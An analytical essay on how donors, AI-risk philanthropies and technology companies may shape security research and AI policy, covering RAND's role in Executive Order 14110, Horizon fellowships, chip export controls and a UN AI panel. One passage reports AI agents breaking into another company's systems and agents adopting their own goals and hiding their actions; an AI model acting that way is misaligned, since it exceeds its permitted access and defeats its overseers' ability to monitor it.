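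Egeland and Pelopidas say their evidence shows that Craig and Ruzicka's argument about money and conformity is plausible but doesn't prove it, which seems about right. In their recommendations they go further, suggesting that scholars and journalists should arguably treat institutes that take large stakeholder donations as public relations operations. Their interviews don't support such a sweeping rule, and it is hard to reconcile with their remark elsewhere that they rely on the work of many of these think tanks.

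### How AI differs from nuclear policy

Funders of security research on AI disagree much more than the nuclear funders did. A defence ministry may want its forces to adopt AI faster, a chipmaker may want fewer export limits, and an AI-risk philanthropy may want more caution from both. An analyst whom one funder rejects therefore has a fair chance of getting money from another.

In one of the nuclear interviews, the former defence ministry grant manager said that rival factions in the government, divided over issues such as Iran's nuclear programme, had been known to fund different think tanks. Such rivalry keeps more than one opinion in circulation, but only opinions that some funder finds useful. Researchers who think AI will make little difference to the balance of power might struggle to find a sponsor, because armed forces that are buying AI, companies that are selling it and donors who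 fear it all have reasons to think it important.

Coefficient Giving's size makes the AI field more like the nuclear field. Researchers at several specialist centres must consider the same donor, and its departure would probably hurt them more than MacArthur's hurt nuclear analysts. Large multi-year grants for general support resemble the secure funding that reassured one nuclear interviewee, but they eventually come up for renewal. An AI-risk philanthropy has less use than an arms company for a think tank's good name. Its most likely motive is to spread ideas it believes in, as the foreign ministry's was. That motive gives a funder the most reason to care whom it supports.

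Some people who want this money acknowledge its drawbacks. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a proposal for an institution that would watch for signs of AI escaping human control, recommends philanthropy as the main source of funds because it can be independent of the AI companies. But it warns that the donors are "not ideologically neutral", and that their assumptions about AI risk could influence what the institution monitors and how it presents its findings. Most of the donors are in the United States, with a smaller group in Britain, so an institution that relied on them might also find it hard to act as an international body.

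### Interviews about AI

We found no interviews that ask security scholars how funding affects their work on AI. The closest evidence concerns AI regulation and AI safety, the field aimed at preventing serious harm from advanced AI.

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics, think-tank staff and grantmakers, conducted in January and February 2024. In ten of them, the experts raised what the study calls academic capture, in which companies influence scholars who then influence officials. Interviewees thought much the same could happen at think tanks. They described filtering in similar terms to the nuclear study, saying that companies can back researchers whose sincere views already suit the industry instead of paying anyone to change their mind. Companies can also influence research without giving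 grants, because academics often depend on company computing power and may end up doing work that suits those companies.

Interviewees also reported that companies regularly tell policymakers that regulation would make the United States lose an AI arms race with China. The companies have a commercial interest in this claim about national security, so officials would need independent security scholars to assess it. Even so, most of the experts did not think industry had captured American AI policy.

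The interviewers showed people a table of possible mechanisms, including academic capture, before asking which ones mattered, so the figure of ten out of 17 partly reflects the prompt. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They also asked only about industry, so an expert who worried more about the Pentagon or AI-risk philanthropy had little opportunity to say so.

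Funding can filter out concern about AI risk as well as favour it. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) draws partly on 46 interviews from 2016 to 2021 about effective altruism and related communities. Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the most cost-effective ways to do good, and it has close ties to AI-risk philanthropy. For one computer science professor, the ordinary sources of academic money discouraged work on AI safety. He said he might be working on it if he were a better person, but "I would stop getting funding" and could then support fewer students.

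By contrast, other researchers now describe incentives to do safety research. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* quotes a 2024 paper in which the computer scientists Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe explained why academics were taking up a fashionable branch of the field, the study of how AI models work internally: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." We can't judge the quality of the research from the professor's reluctance or the later enthusiasm. Money also isn't the only reason people come to support AI safety. A graduate student quoted by Taillandier and colleagues had doubted the case for it on technical grounds, but changed his mind after thinking about the moral importance of future people.

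In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) examined the AI safety community's web forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions to see how it recruits people and produces knowledge. They argue that these activities reinforce one another and hold together a single community with shared values and methods, whose members work in technology companies, universities and policy organisations. If so, a company researcher and a think-tank analyst who agree about AI risk may both have learned their views from that community, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than their different employers suggest.

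Shazeda Ahmed began the work in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was putting large sums into the field through his FTX Future Fund. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed said that some computer science professors had used the money to take a semester off teaching and saw it as just another grant, without looking into the beliefs behind it. Bankman-Fried's company collapsed and the fund dissolved in 2022, yet Ahmed found the community bigger than ever in 2024. It evidently survived the loss of one rich donor, although other large donors, including Open Philanthropy, were still giving.

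Ahmed is a critic of the AI safety community, and the study appeared in a journal issue that also took a critical view. The issue's editors told Hendrix that earlier reviewers had pressed contributors not to write about power or sound so negative about their community. The editors then had the contributors review one another's papers. This helped to publish work that computer scientists might have rejected, but it also meant that like-minded contributors reviewed the study, which is about how people with similar views reinforce one another.

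A former OpenAI employee gave Transformer a more direct account of self-censorship. He said that policy, communications and legal staff searched draft papers for anything unflattering. The process "definitely shapes what projects people are even willing to take on", he said, because nobody wants to spend months on something the company won't release. He was speaking anonymously about one company, but he described the same anticipation as the nuclear analysts. Filtering can also happen without a funder. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been vetting applicants for a new team, said it was much easier to take on someone he already knew.

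Transformer gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving. The article criticised the small circle of donors behind AI safety and named Coefficient Giving as the most prominent. Here a grantee publicly criticised its main funder's field, though one article isn't enough to tell what else the outlet might have left out.

Interviewers can also filter opinion through their choice of whom to approach. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with AI safety researchers, acknowledges that everyone approached already accepted, at least to some extent, that AI could threaten human survival. These interviewees can explain their disagreements about method, but they can't represent people who considered the field and went elsewhere.

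*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on interviews conducted in August and September 2025 with researchers, many of them at leading AI companies, about automation, risk and regulation. *Levers of Power in the Field of AI* (2025) presents senior decision-makers' questionnaire answers as twelve fictional characters, which protects the respondents but makes it hard to connect an answer with a particular kind of funder. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociology paper from August 2026, maps who works with whom in AI safety and finds that researchers with mixed credentials link universities to companies. A similar map of security research on AI would show which analysts share collaborators, but someone would still have to ask them which topics they had avoided, and why.

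## Reported cases: philanthropies concerned with AI risk

Most of the evidence on how AI-risk philanthropy affects particular institutions comes from journalists and politicians, who tend to publish when something looks wrong. Their accounts often fail to distinguish between shared belief, financial interest and influence, though each can exist without the others. For example, a donor and a researcher may both fear that advanced AI could escape human control, the donor may own part of an AI company, and the researcher's advice may end up in a law.

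### RAND and the executive order

In the best-documented case, RAND helped the White House with Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. Section 4 required companies developing very capable AI models to give the government training records and safety test results. The companies also had to report who held the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how they protected the weights from theft.

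That December, Politico reported that RAND's senior information scientist, Jeff Alstott, and some colleagues had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for Section 4. RAND said it had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. A letter on the Senate Commerce Committee's website (2024) repeats both accounts and adds that RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had acknowledged the help days before Biden signed the order. Matheny and Alstott had both worked at the White House until 2022, so it was consulting recent colleagues.

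Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, appears to have given RAND about $26 million in 2023. Press reports put the figure at a little over $15 million. Two gifts for AI work came to $16 million, and the second arrived in October, the month of the order. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), which appeared two weeks before the order, also lists $10 million in May for biosecurity research. The $26 million total assumes that the three gifts were separate, as their dates and purposes suggest.

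Politico obtained a recording of a meeting where RAND employees raised concerns about the organization's work on AI. According to Schreckinger's *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023), some worried that RAND had become a vehicle for putting the ideas of effective altruism into policy. They objected to whose ideas RAND was promoting, and nobody in the article alleges that a donor changed a finding.

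RAND replied that Open Philanthropy's money did not influence the substance of its recommendations. Sella Nevo, who directed a RAND centre on biological threats that Open Philanthropy helped fund, told VentureBeat that the Politico story had a "conspiratorial tone" and that advising policymakers "is literally what we do". Nevo had just published a report with Alstott and others on protecting model weights. He said the order's rules on weights came from voluntary commitments made to the White House months before that report.

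RAND clearly had some influence on the order, but it is much less certain that Open Philanthropy influenced RAND's advice. On 19 April 2023, the month of the first gift, Alstott emailed several people a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI. He wrote that he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff, that it was "not a RAND report", and that the recipients should keep it off the public internet. RAND later said this was because the plan wasn't final. Alstott had probably held these views for some time, so the gifts more likely went to RAND because RAND's leaders already thought this way than changed what they thought. That would be perspective filtering, and the gifts would still have paid for more work along the same lines.

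The White House didn't take everything RAND's people proposed. Alstott and Matheny both recommended licensing, but the order only required companies to report.

### The Senate letter

Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, sent the letter to Matheny on 13 September 2024. He demanded a full account of RAND's role in the order and the names of everyone who had worked on it. Some of his claims are much stronger than others.

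| Claim in the letter | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| RAND helped to draft the order | RAND agrees, but describes a smaller role than Politico does |
| The order contains all six recommendations from Alstott's Senate testimony | Two public documents that anyone can compare |
| Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on AI risks | Open Philanthropy's grant pages |
| Matheny sits on the board of Horizon, a fellowship programme that Open Philanthropy funds | Horizon's website |
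| Matheny is a trustee of Anthropic | An announcement from September 2023, out of date when Cruz wrote |
| Tasha McCauley connects RAND with OpenAI | An adjunct post at RAND, but she had left OpenAI's board ten months earlier |
| Open Philanthropy is "the charitable arm of these AI companies" | A news article, though Moskovitz and Tuna supply most of the money |
| RAND helped the administration to censor social media | Research contracts on misinformation, which don't show any censorship |

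The six matching recommendations are the strongest evidence, but they don't show where the ideas came from. Alstott testified on 19 September 2023, less than six weeks before Biden signed the order. If RAND was already sending drafts to the White House, he may have been telling Congress much the same thing. The order and the testimony may also have drawn on proposals already circulating, as Nevo said of the rules on weights.

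Cruz had a point about the trusteeship, though he got the date wrong. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a five-person body that can choose a growing share of the company's board, and eventually a majority. Matheny was one of the first five. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes a note saying that he stepped down in December 2023 "to preempt any potential conflicts of interest" with RAND's policy work. His term was due to end that month anyway, according to VentureBeat.

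Matheny had therefore left nine months before Cruz wrote to him, but he was a trustee when Biden signed the order. RAND said it had reviewed the post for conflicts, and Anthropic describes its trustees as "financially disinterested". That rules out financial gain, the simplest motive, but someone who helps choose a company's directors still has a responsibility towards that company while advising the government on how to regulate it. The issue has since come up at another think tank, CNAS, whose chief executive, Richard Fontaine, also became an Anthropic trustee.

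Money went from Open Philanthropy and Moskovitz to the AI companies, not the other way, as Cruz's phrase "charitable arm" implies. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. In October 2023 Luke Muehlhauser, who recommended several of the gifts to RAND, was one of Anthropic's four directors, though Open Philanthropy said he had no financial interest in the company. Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. These facts establish a conflict of interest even if the philanthropy was not a branch of the companies.

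The companies' potential gain is harder to establish. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that licensing would entrench the few firms able to comply with it. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, replied that rules for the most advanced models would burden the big companies and so help smaller ones. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had urged Congress to adopt licensing, but Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed it, so Anthropic's interests do not easily explain why Alstott and Matheny promoted it.

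### The Horizon fellowships

The Horizon Institute for Public Service pays the salaries of technology specialists who work in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy "effectively created" it in 2022, according to Politico, and set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. By October 2023, more than a dozen fellows were working on AI. Three senators leading the Senate's work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A fourth, Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing law, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Pentagon, the State Department, RAND and CSET.

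Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that the programme didn't screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks and had no particular policy goals. Levine said that Open Philanthropy had played no active part in screening or placing fellows. But in an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy had said that the programme would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", though it also said that the programme valued ideological diversity and didn't expect fellows to hold any particular worldview. Even if nobody screened applicants afterwards, a description like this would have encouraged some people to apply and put off others.

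Zwetsloot's main defence is that the government lacks people who understand the technology. He said that offices should ideally have their own experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists don't overpower them, and that he hoped programmes like his would one day be unnecessary. Many of the programme's critics agree that there is a shortage. The Senate Commerce Committee hired its Horizon fellow full time before Cruz named the programme in his letter, though his party was in the minority and may have had no say in the hiring.

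The shortage explains why a senator's office would accept a free specialist, but not why so many of the specialists come from a programme with one main donor. Other organisations, such as TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also place fellows in Congress. The shortage would be a stronger defence if donors with different views of AI paid for similar numbers of fellows.

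Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, wanted a stricter rule under which congressional fellows wouldn't work on issues where their funder has policy interests. That rule would keep Horizon's AI fellows from working on AI, the one subject the offices needed them for. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the House's ethics office, asked only for full disclosure, which would burden the offices much less. Fortune (2023) described the influence as covert, but Politico found many of the placements on Horizon's own website. Horizon's link to Open Philanthropy was harder to see, and Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's money still came from its first donor.

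The placements are good evidence of access. At least two fellows attended a closed Senate meeting on AI that September, and Open Philanthropy had expected fellows to help draft legislation. The offices that replied to Politico said senators or senior staff made the decisions. Showing influence would require comparing drafts of a bill from before and after a fellow worked on it.

### Extinction and China

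Critics accuse AI-risk philanthropy of drawing attention away from harms that AI already causes. Raji called the focus on speculative dangers "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing", and feared it would lead lawmakers to neglect bias, misinformation and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who helped write an earlier White House document on AI and civil rights, argued that Congress has so little patience for technology that it may act only once. If so, focusing on extinction takes time away from every other issue. Analysts can discuss both kinds of harm at once, as RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, argued, but Congress may not be able to.

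Brendan Bordelon, the Politico reporter who covered these stories, told Schreckinger that Open Philanthropy's money had a "chilling effect". He said policy experts who thought the extinction risk lacked evidence were reluctant to say so on the record because they might want funding. Others expected AI to develop in fits and starts like any other technology, and their argument was "not getting a lot of money or attention". Bordelon was summarizing what unnamed people told him, but his account closely matches what nuclear analysts told Egeland and Pelopidas about views that no funder wanted.

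Bordelon didn't think the choice was simply between altruism and lobbying. He said that, since the money comes from technology, one easy explanation for the focus on extinction was that it is a deliberate distraction from rules on privacy, bias and copyright that could hurt AI companies. But he said even critics believed most of the people involved were sincere.

A different criticism, from the left, is that this money has made American policy more hostile to China. In 2024 Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* argued that CSET appeared to have carefully directed the Biden administration's October 2022 export controls on advanced chips. It pointed out that White House officials who came from CSET had previously written and spoken about using such controls to slow China's progress in AI.

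The conservative Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) has since added to this account, using records obtained through a freedom of information request. They show that Matheny, then at the White House, recruited Ben Buchanan from CSET to work on AI policy. Buchanan became one of the main architects of the chip controls. Georgetown University kept paying his salary, but the government reimbursed the university each month, so unlike the Horizon fellows, he was not funded by a donor. Buchanan told the Examiner that he had followed all the ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff".

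People from CSET therefore did influence the controls, as officials. A financial motive is less convincing. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic in 2021, but the company had not released a product by October 2022, and the Examiner's evidence that Anthropic wanted the controls is a letter from 2025. The controls also do not look like something Open Philanthropy ordered, since it had warned against a single-minded pursuit of technological superiority when it gave CSET its first grant. Either its grantees reached their own conclusions, or Open Philanthropy came to think that slowing a rival would make a race less dangerous.

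The two criticisms can both be true, even though they seem opposed because one is about science fiction and the other about hard-headed rivalry. Someone who believes that the most advanced AI could cause a catastrophe or decide a war will probably want to limit who can build it, at home and abroad, and will probably think biased hiring software is a smaller problem. In *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, Matsakis (2023) found several new groups, most linked to effective altruism. Some wanted limits on advanced models or tighter controls on chip exports to China. One of them, IAPS, got its money through another organisation funded by Open Philanthropy and was coordinating with CNAS, also an Open Philanthropy grantee.

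This overlap doesn't show that philanthropy caused the change in American policy, since many politicians in both parties wanted to be tougher on China for reasons unrelated to AI risk. A count of what CSET, RAND and CNAS published before and after each grant would test both criticisms better than quotations can.

Critics mainly object to which people and subjects get money, but the grantees have mostly responded by denying that donors dictate their conclusions. RAND gave assurances of this kind, and a CSET spokesperson told Politico that the centre had "complete and independent discretion" over its projects and recommendations, and that some of its researchers emphasised present harms. Levine came closer to answering the critics when he said that many of Open Philanthropy's grantees in AI policy "don't particularly share our concerns around catastrophic risks". Open Philanthropy publishes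 its grants, so an outsider could check how much money those grantees receive.

### Donors with a stake in AI companies

In 2023 Moskovitz promised to put any returns from his Anthropic investment into philanthropy. In 2025 he transferred the stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict, according to the Washington Examiner. This largely removes the suspicion that he is trying to enrich himself. But the charity can now give away more if Anthropic does well, which gives its grantees a new, small and indirect interest in the company's success. Jaan Tallinn, another RAND donor, was an early investor in Anthropic and DeepMind, according to the Digital Watch Observatory's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*.

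Much more of this money may be coming. Stan reported that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to fund $40 billion a year in giving, which he put at four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. His projection depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing on the stock market. It also covers all causes, so only part of the money would go to AI risk, and even less to security research.

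Only Anthropic has listed so far. It began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 after raising a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its staff could sell a tenth of their shares that day, Dina (2026) noted in *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'*. In August, OpenAI's finance chief had told staff to expect a listing in 2027 or sooner, Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*. By 1 December the company was aiming for the first half of 2027, and it had cut its target valuation from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion because investors were less interested than it had hoped, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

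Some of the new donors will presumably be Anthropic employees, many of whom joined because they worry about AI risk and still own most of their shares. Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook and funded work on AI risk for years before he invested in Anthropic, so his concern about AI risk evidently came before his financial interest in the company. Belief and financial interest will be much harder to separate in employees who became rich at an AI company and then fund research on AI.

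Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, reported in the Washington Examiner that allies of Anthropic were backing organisations that warn about AI. "Allies" could mean shareholders, who gain if Anthropic does, or people who merely agree with the company about the dangers. A warning about AI in general is also weak evidence of loyalty to Anthropic, because Anthropic builds AI.

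Two months later, on the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). The center had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy in late 2022. It had also joined scientists, lawyers and technology executives in signing *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding" to court investors and of lobbying for self-serving regulation. Another signatory, Max Tegmark, chairs the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded.

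The signatories from AI-risk groups attack Anthropic for taking too lightly the danger that AI could escape human control, even though they have donors who own shares in the company. But they still hold the belief that attracted those donors, that the danger is real. A grantee that studied the danger and concluded that it was small would be a stronger sign of independence from AI-risk philanthropy.

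### The UN's panel on AI

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, in August 2025. On 21 September 2026 the panel published *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, a brief on the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The panel wrote that the breach showed basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do. It suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security between states.

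Four days later, the British outlet Byline Times published Nafeez Ahmed's *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (2026), which reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it was assessing, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

Such ties don't show that money swayed anyone's judgement. The brief embarrassed OpenAI, which a donor with money in OpenAI is unlikely to have wanted. An investor in Anthropic might welcome a rival's embarrassment, but the panel blamed the way companies currently train AI agents, and Anthropic trains agents too. Shared belief explains the brief better than money does, since donors who fear a loss of control would agree with most of it. An expert with no such donors might agree too, because OpenAI's agents did break into another company's systems. The panel was also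 fairly restrained and did not predict a severe loss of control.

Governments had made a dispute like this likely. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that they could not agree on detailed principles for the panel and adopted a vague resolution instead. By contrast, an assembly of all member states sets the rules for the UN's climate panel and its biodiversity counterpart, including rules on conflicts of interest. In July, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) had warned in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel's first report didn't settle how the panel's independence was secured or demonstrated.

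Some critics think the panel is too easy on AI companies. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objected that the panel's first report defined AI without mentioning the people who build and train it, which makes it harder to hold them accountable. The September brief partly answers this objection because it discusses neglected cybersecurity, which is a human failure. But a reader who shares Salvaggio's concern could still ask why the panel considered the agents' goals the more serious problem.

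The brief may also not be a separate source from Redwood Research, the Coefficient Giving grantee that investigated the breach for OpenAI. If the panel relied on Redwood's findings, its agreement with them adds little evidence, whoever pays the panel's members. Those members also keep their other jobs. According to the panel's *Panel Members* page, its co-chair Yoshua Bengio is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that does AI research. A useful register of interests would therefore have to list the donors to members' institutions as well as the members' own shares and fees.

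## Reported cases: technology companies

Technology companies can often estimate the financial effect of the policies that security analysts assess, such as a law that would break up a company or block a sale. This makes a company's interest easier to identify than that of an AI-risk philanthropy, but the effect of the company's funding on research is just as hard to establish.

### Gifts to foreign policy think tanks

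In 2019–20 Google, Amazon, Facebook and Apple gave at least $1.2 million to four Washington think tanks (CSIS, CNAS, Brookings and the Hudson Institute), up from at least $625,000 in 2017–18. The figures come from the Financial Times' *Big Tech increases funding to US foreign policy think-tanks* (2022). An excerpt in the Greek outlet Proto Thema also gives upper limits of $1.2 million for the earlier period and $2.7 million for the later one.

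The total is far more likely to have roughly doubled than to have stayed the same. The two ranges meet at $1.2 million, so the total could have stayed the same only if the early gifts were as large as the disclosures allow and the later ones as small as they allow.

The companies were arguing at the time that stricter competition rules would benefit China, and the Financial Times presented the gifts as a way of advancing that argument. Amazon, at least, was also giving to many more groups of other kinds. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies ramp up spending on political influence groups* reported that Amazon funded 42 outside organisations in 2015 and 251 in 2020, and cited pressure over monopoly and the company's pursuit of government cloud contracts. A company seeking such contracts has a reason to support a defence think tank even if the think tank never writes about competition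 law.

MapLight's *Facebook, Google and Amazon Pour Money Into Policy Shops* reports that Google has answered criticism of its gifts to climate-sceptic groups by saying that sponsorship "doesn't mean that we endorse that organization's entire agenda". That is a fair account of what Google believes, but it doesn't address how the money affects the recipients.

Nobody seems to have repeated the Financial Times count with the newer AI and defence companies included. Two donor lists give a partial update. CSIS's *Corporations* is undated, but the centre says its donor lists cover the year to September 2025. *Our Supporters* names everyone who gave the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, more than $10,000 in its past fiscal year.

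| Company | Gift to CSIS | On ITIF's list |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $250,000 or more | Yes |
| Google (Alphabet) | $100,000–$249,999 | Yes |
| Microsoft | $100,000–$249,999 | Yes |
| Meta (formerly Facebook) | $50,000–$99,999 | Yes |
| Nvidia | $50,000–$99,999 | Yes |
| Apple | $5,000–$49,999 | Yes |
| Anthropic | Not listed | Yes |
| OpenAI, Palantir, Anduril | Not listed | No |

The four companies in the Financial Times analysis gave CSIS at least $405,000, about a third of the minimum they gave all four think tanks in 2019–20. The older companies are evidently still giving. The newer ones are mostly absent from donor lists, although *All Donors*, a copy of the Quincy tracker's donor table, records at least $50,000 from Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons. The newer companies' executives may also give in their own names, and many think tanks publish no donor list.

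AI companies spend far more on politics than these lists show them giving to think tanks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $37 million on federal lobbying from the start of 2024 to September 2026, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). A $100,000 gift is small by comparison, but it can matter a good deal to a research programme with six staff. Unlike a lobbyist, a think tank can also appear to have no client.

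### How a commercial interest becomes a security argument

Apple and Google make money from their control of app stores, which the Open App Markets Act, a proposed American law, would have loosened. Lower profits are a weak argument to put to a senator, but a company can present its loss as a national one by arguing that lower profits mean less research, which will slow American innovation and let China catch up. A former general or intelligence chief can repeat this argument with more authority than a lobbyist, and a senator who hears it from that person may think of it as security advice.

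In 2022, Donald Trump's former national security adviser Robert O'Brien, former director of national intelligence John Ratcliffe and former White House aide Brian Cavanaugh wrote to congressional leaders about the app store bill and similar proposals. According to Fang, an investigative journalist, they said that China would welcome anything that might "diminish the strength of the U.S. tech industry". Fang also alleges undisclosed payments to former intelligence officials. iThinkDifferent's *Apple and other tech giants trying to curb antitrust legislation*, a summary of a Financial Times report, mentions 12 former national security officials who defended the companies.

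The sentence about China is almost certainly true, but it assumes that the bills would weaken the industry, which is what the senators had to decide. More competition could also strengthen the industry by helping smaller American firms. A think tank could usefully study how much research the companies would have cut and whether any of it mattered to the armed forces. An analyst who skips those questions and starts from competition with China has adopted the company's argument, whether or not the company donated to the think tank.

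Defence technology companies have a more direct interest in Pentagon policy, because the Pentagon is their customer. Shyam Sankar of Palantir, which makes software for analysing battlefield data, called for a "defense Reformation" in how the government buys technology. Anduril published a 7,000-word plea for changes in buying rules. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) describes both as part of a wider group that uses the threat from China to argue for speed and deregulation. The Brennan Center for Justice's *The Business of Military AI* reports that the two companies have increased their share of defence revenue faster than most comparable contractors. They would therefore probably gain from faster buying, though they may still be right that the Pentagon is slow.

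In a 2026 analysis, the London think tank Chatham House cites an estimate that American and European defence start-ups raised $7.7 billion in venture capital between January and October 2025, more than double the total for all of 2024. It also describes the rise of "patriotic tech" companies, which present their products as a service to the nation. In 2018 Google limited its work on Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for adopting AI, after its employees walked out in protest. By 2026 several large technology companies were openly taking part. In its manifesto that year, Palantir declared that Silicon Valley "owes a moral debt" to the country.

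Chatham House attributes this change partly to commercial motives, but also to a more dangerous world and real ideological conviction. It warns that governments and companies may become so dependent on each other that both feel pressure to remove safeguards and rush products into use. Analysts would then lose a useful source of disagreement, because a ministry that has staked its plans on a supplier is hardly more willing than the supplier to read that the product fails in bad weather. Governments and companies can still disagree, as the White House and Anthropic did over the use of Anthropic's models, after which the company faced designation as a supply-chain risk.

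### Eric Schmidt as adviser, investor and donor

Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired the National Security Commission on AI, a temporary body Congress created to advise on AI and defence. On 1 March 2021 the commission recommended that the United States aim to keep China two generations behind in chips, and work with Japan and the Netherlands to refuse most export licences for advanced chipmaking equipment. On 28 May Anthropic announced that Schmidt had joined its first big funding round. Both events appear in *英伟达听证会背后，Anthropic派系的五年围猎* (Sleepy, 2026), a Chinese commentary whose title describes a five-year hunt of Nvidia by an Anthropic faction. Later in 2021 Schmidt set up and funded the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that carries on the commission's work.

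Critics argue that someone who invests in AI companies should not lead a body that tells the government how much AI it needs. That is a conflict of interest. His defenders can answer that Congress wanted people who had run technology companies, that he was one commissioner among several, and that the commission published its reasoning, where anyone could challenge it. The last point is the strongest. Having other commissioners is less reassuring because some came from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, which also sell to the government.

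The chip advice is especially hard to attribute to the stake in Anthropic, a new company with nothing to sell. Officials also went further than the commission had. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) recounts that in September 2022 the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said staying "a couple of generations ahead" was no longer enough. A former official told the outlet that work on new controls was well under way that summer, and that Chinese military exercises had made it more urgent.

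Schmidt's think tank matters more when judging whether sources are independent of each other. A congressional aide who finds the same recommendation in the commission's report and in a later paper from the Special Competitive Studies Project may think two separate expert bodies agree, even though Schmidt led the commission and funded the project.

### Limits on AI chip exports

Export controls make a good test case because companies and donors want different things from them. The United States has tightened its limits on chips for China since 2018 to keep its lead and slow China's progress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes how the Trump administration opened a way in January 2026 for Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations briefing called the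 H200 six times better than the best chip then available to China, and said the government now tended to assume that whatever is good for American companies is good for national security.

Nvidia has the most to lose from limits on selling AI chips to China. It could sell as much as $50 billion of them there in a year, according to *Nvidia comes out swinging as Congress weighs limits on China*, which The New York Times published in September 2025. Anthropic wants tighter limits, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has lobbied for them in person. Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026) reported that, after meeting him, Senator Elizabeth Warren announced a bill in February 2026 to ban some chip sales. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, because limits hold back its Chinese competitors. Some AI-risk donors favour limits for a different reason, which is that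 fewer organisations would be able to build dangerous models.

CNAS, which has received money from Open Philanthropy, defends the export controls. It called them a "strategic speed bump" in *Scrapping AI Export Controls Is Self-Defeating* (2025) and complained that lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had won a reversal that gave Beijing what it wanted. A 2020 report by Carrick Flynn for CSET, whose donors include Open Philanthropy and Nvidia, recommended controlling chipmaking equipment first. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, leans against the controls. Its Mark Dalton said that keeping them would give Chinese companies "an imperative" to develop their own chips, according to R Street's *Trump takes a new cut of American tech profits*. The American Enterprise Institute is also broadly pro-market, but its *The Biggest Casualty of the Nvidia Scandal Is China*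 (2026) criticises Huang for supporting China's AI ambitions.

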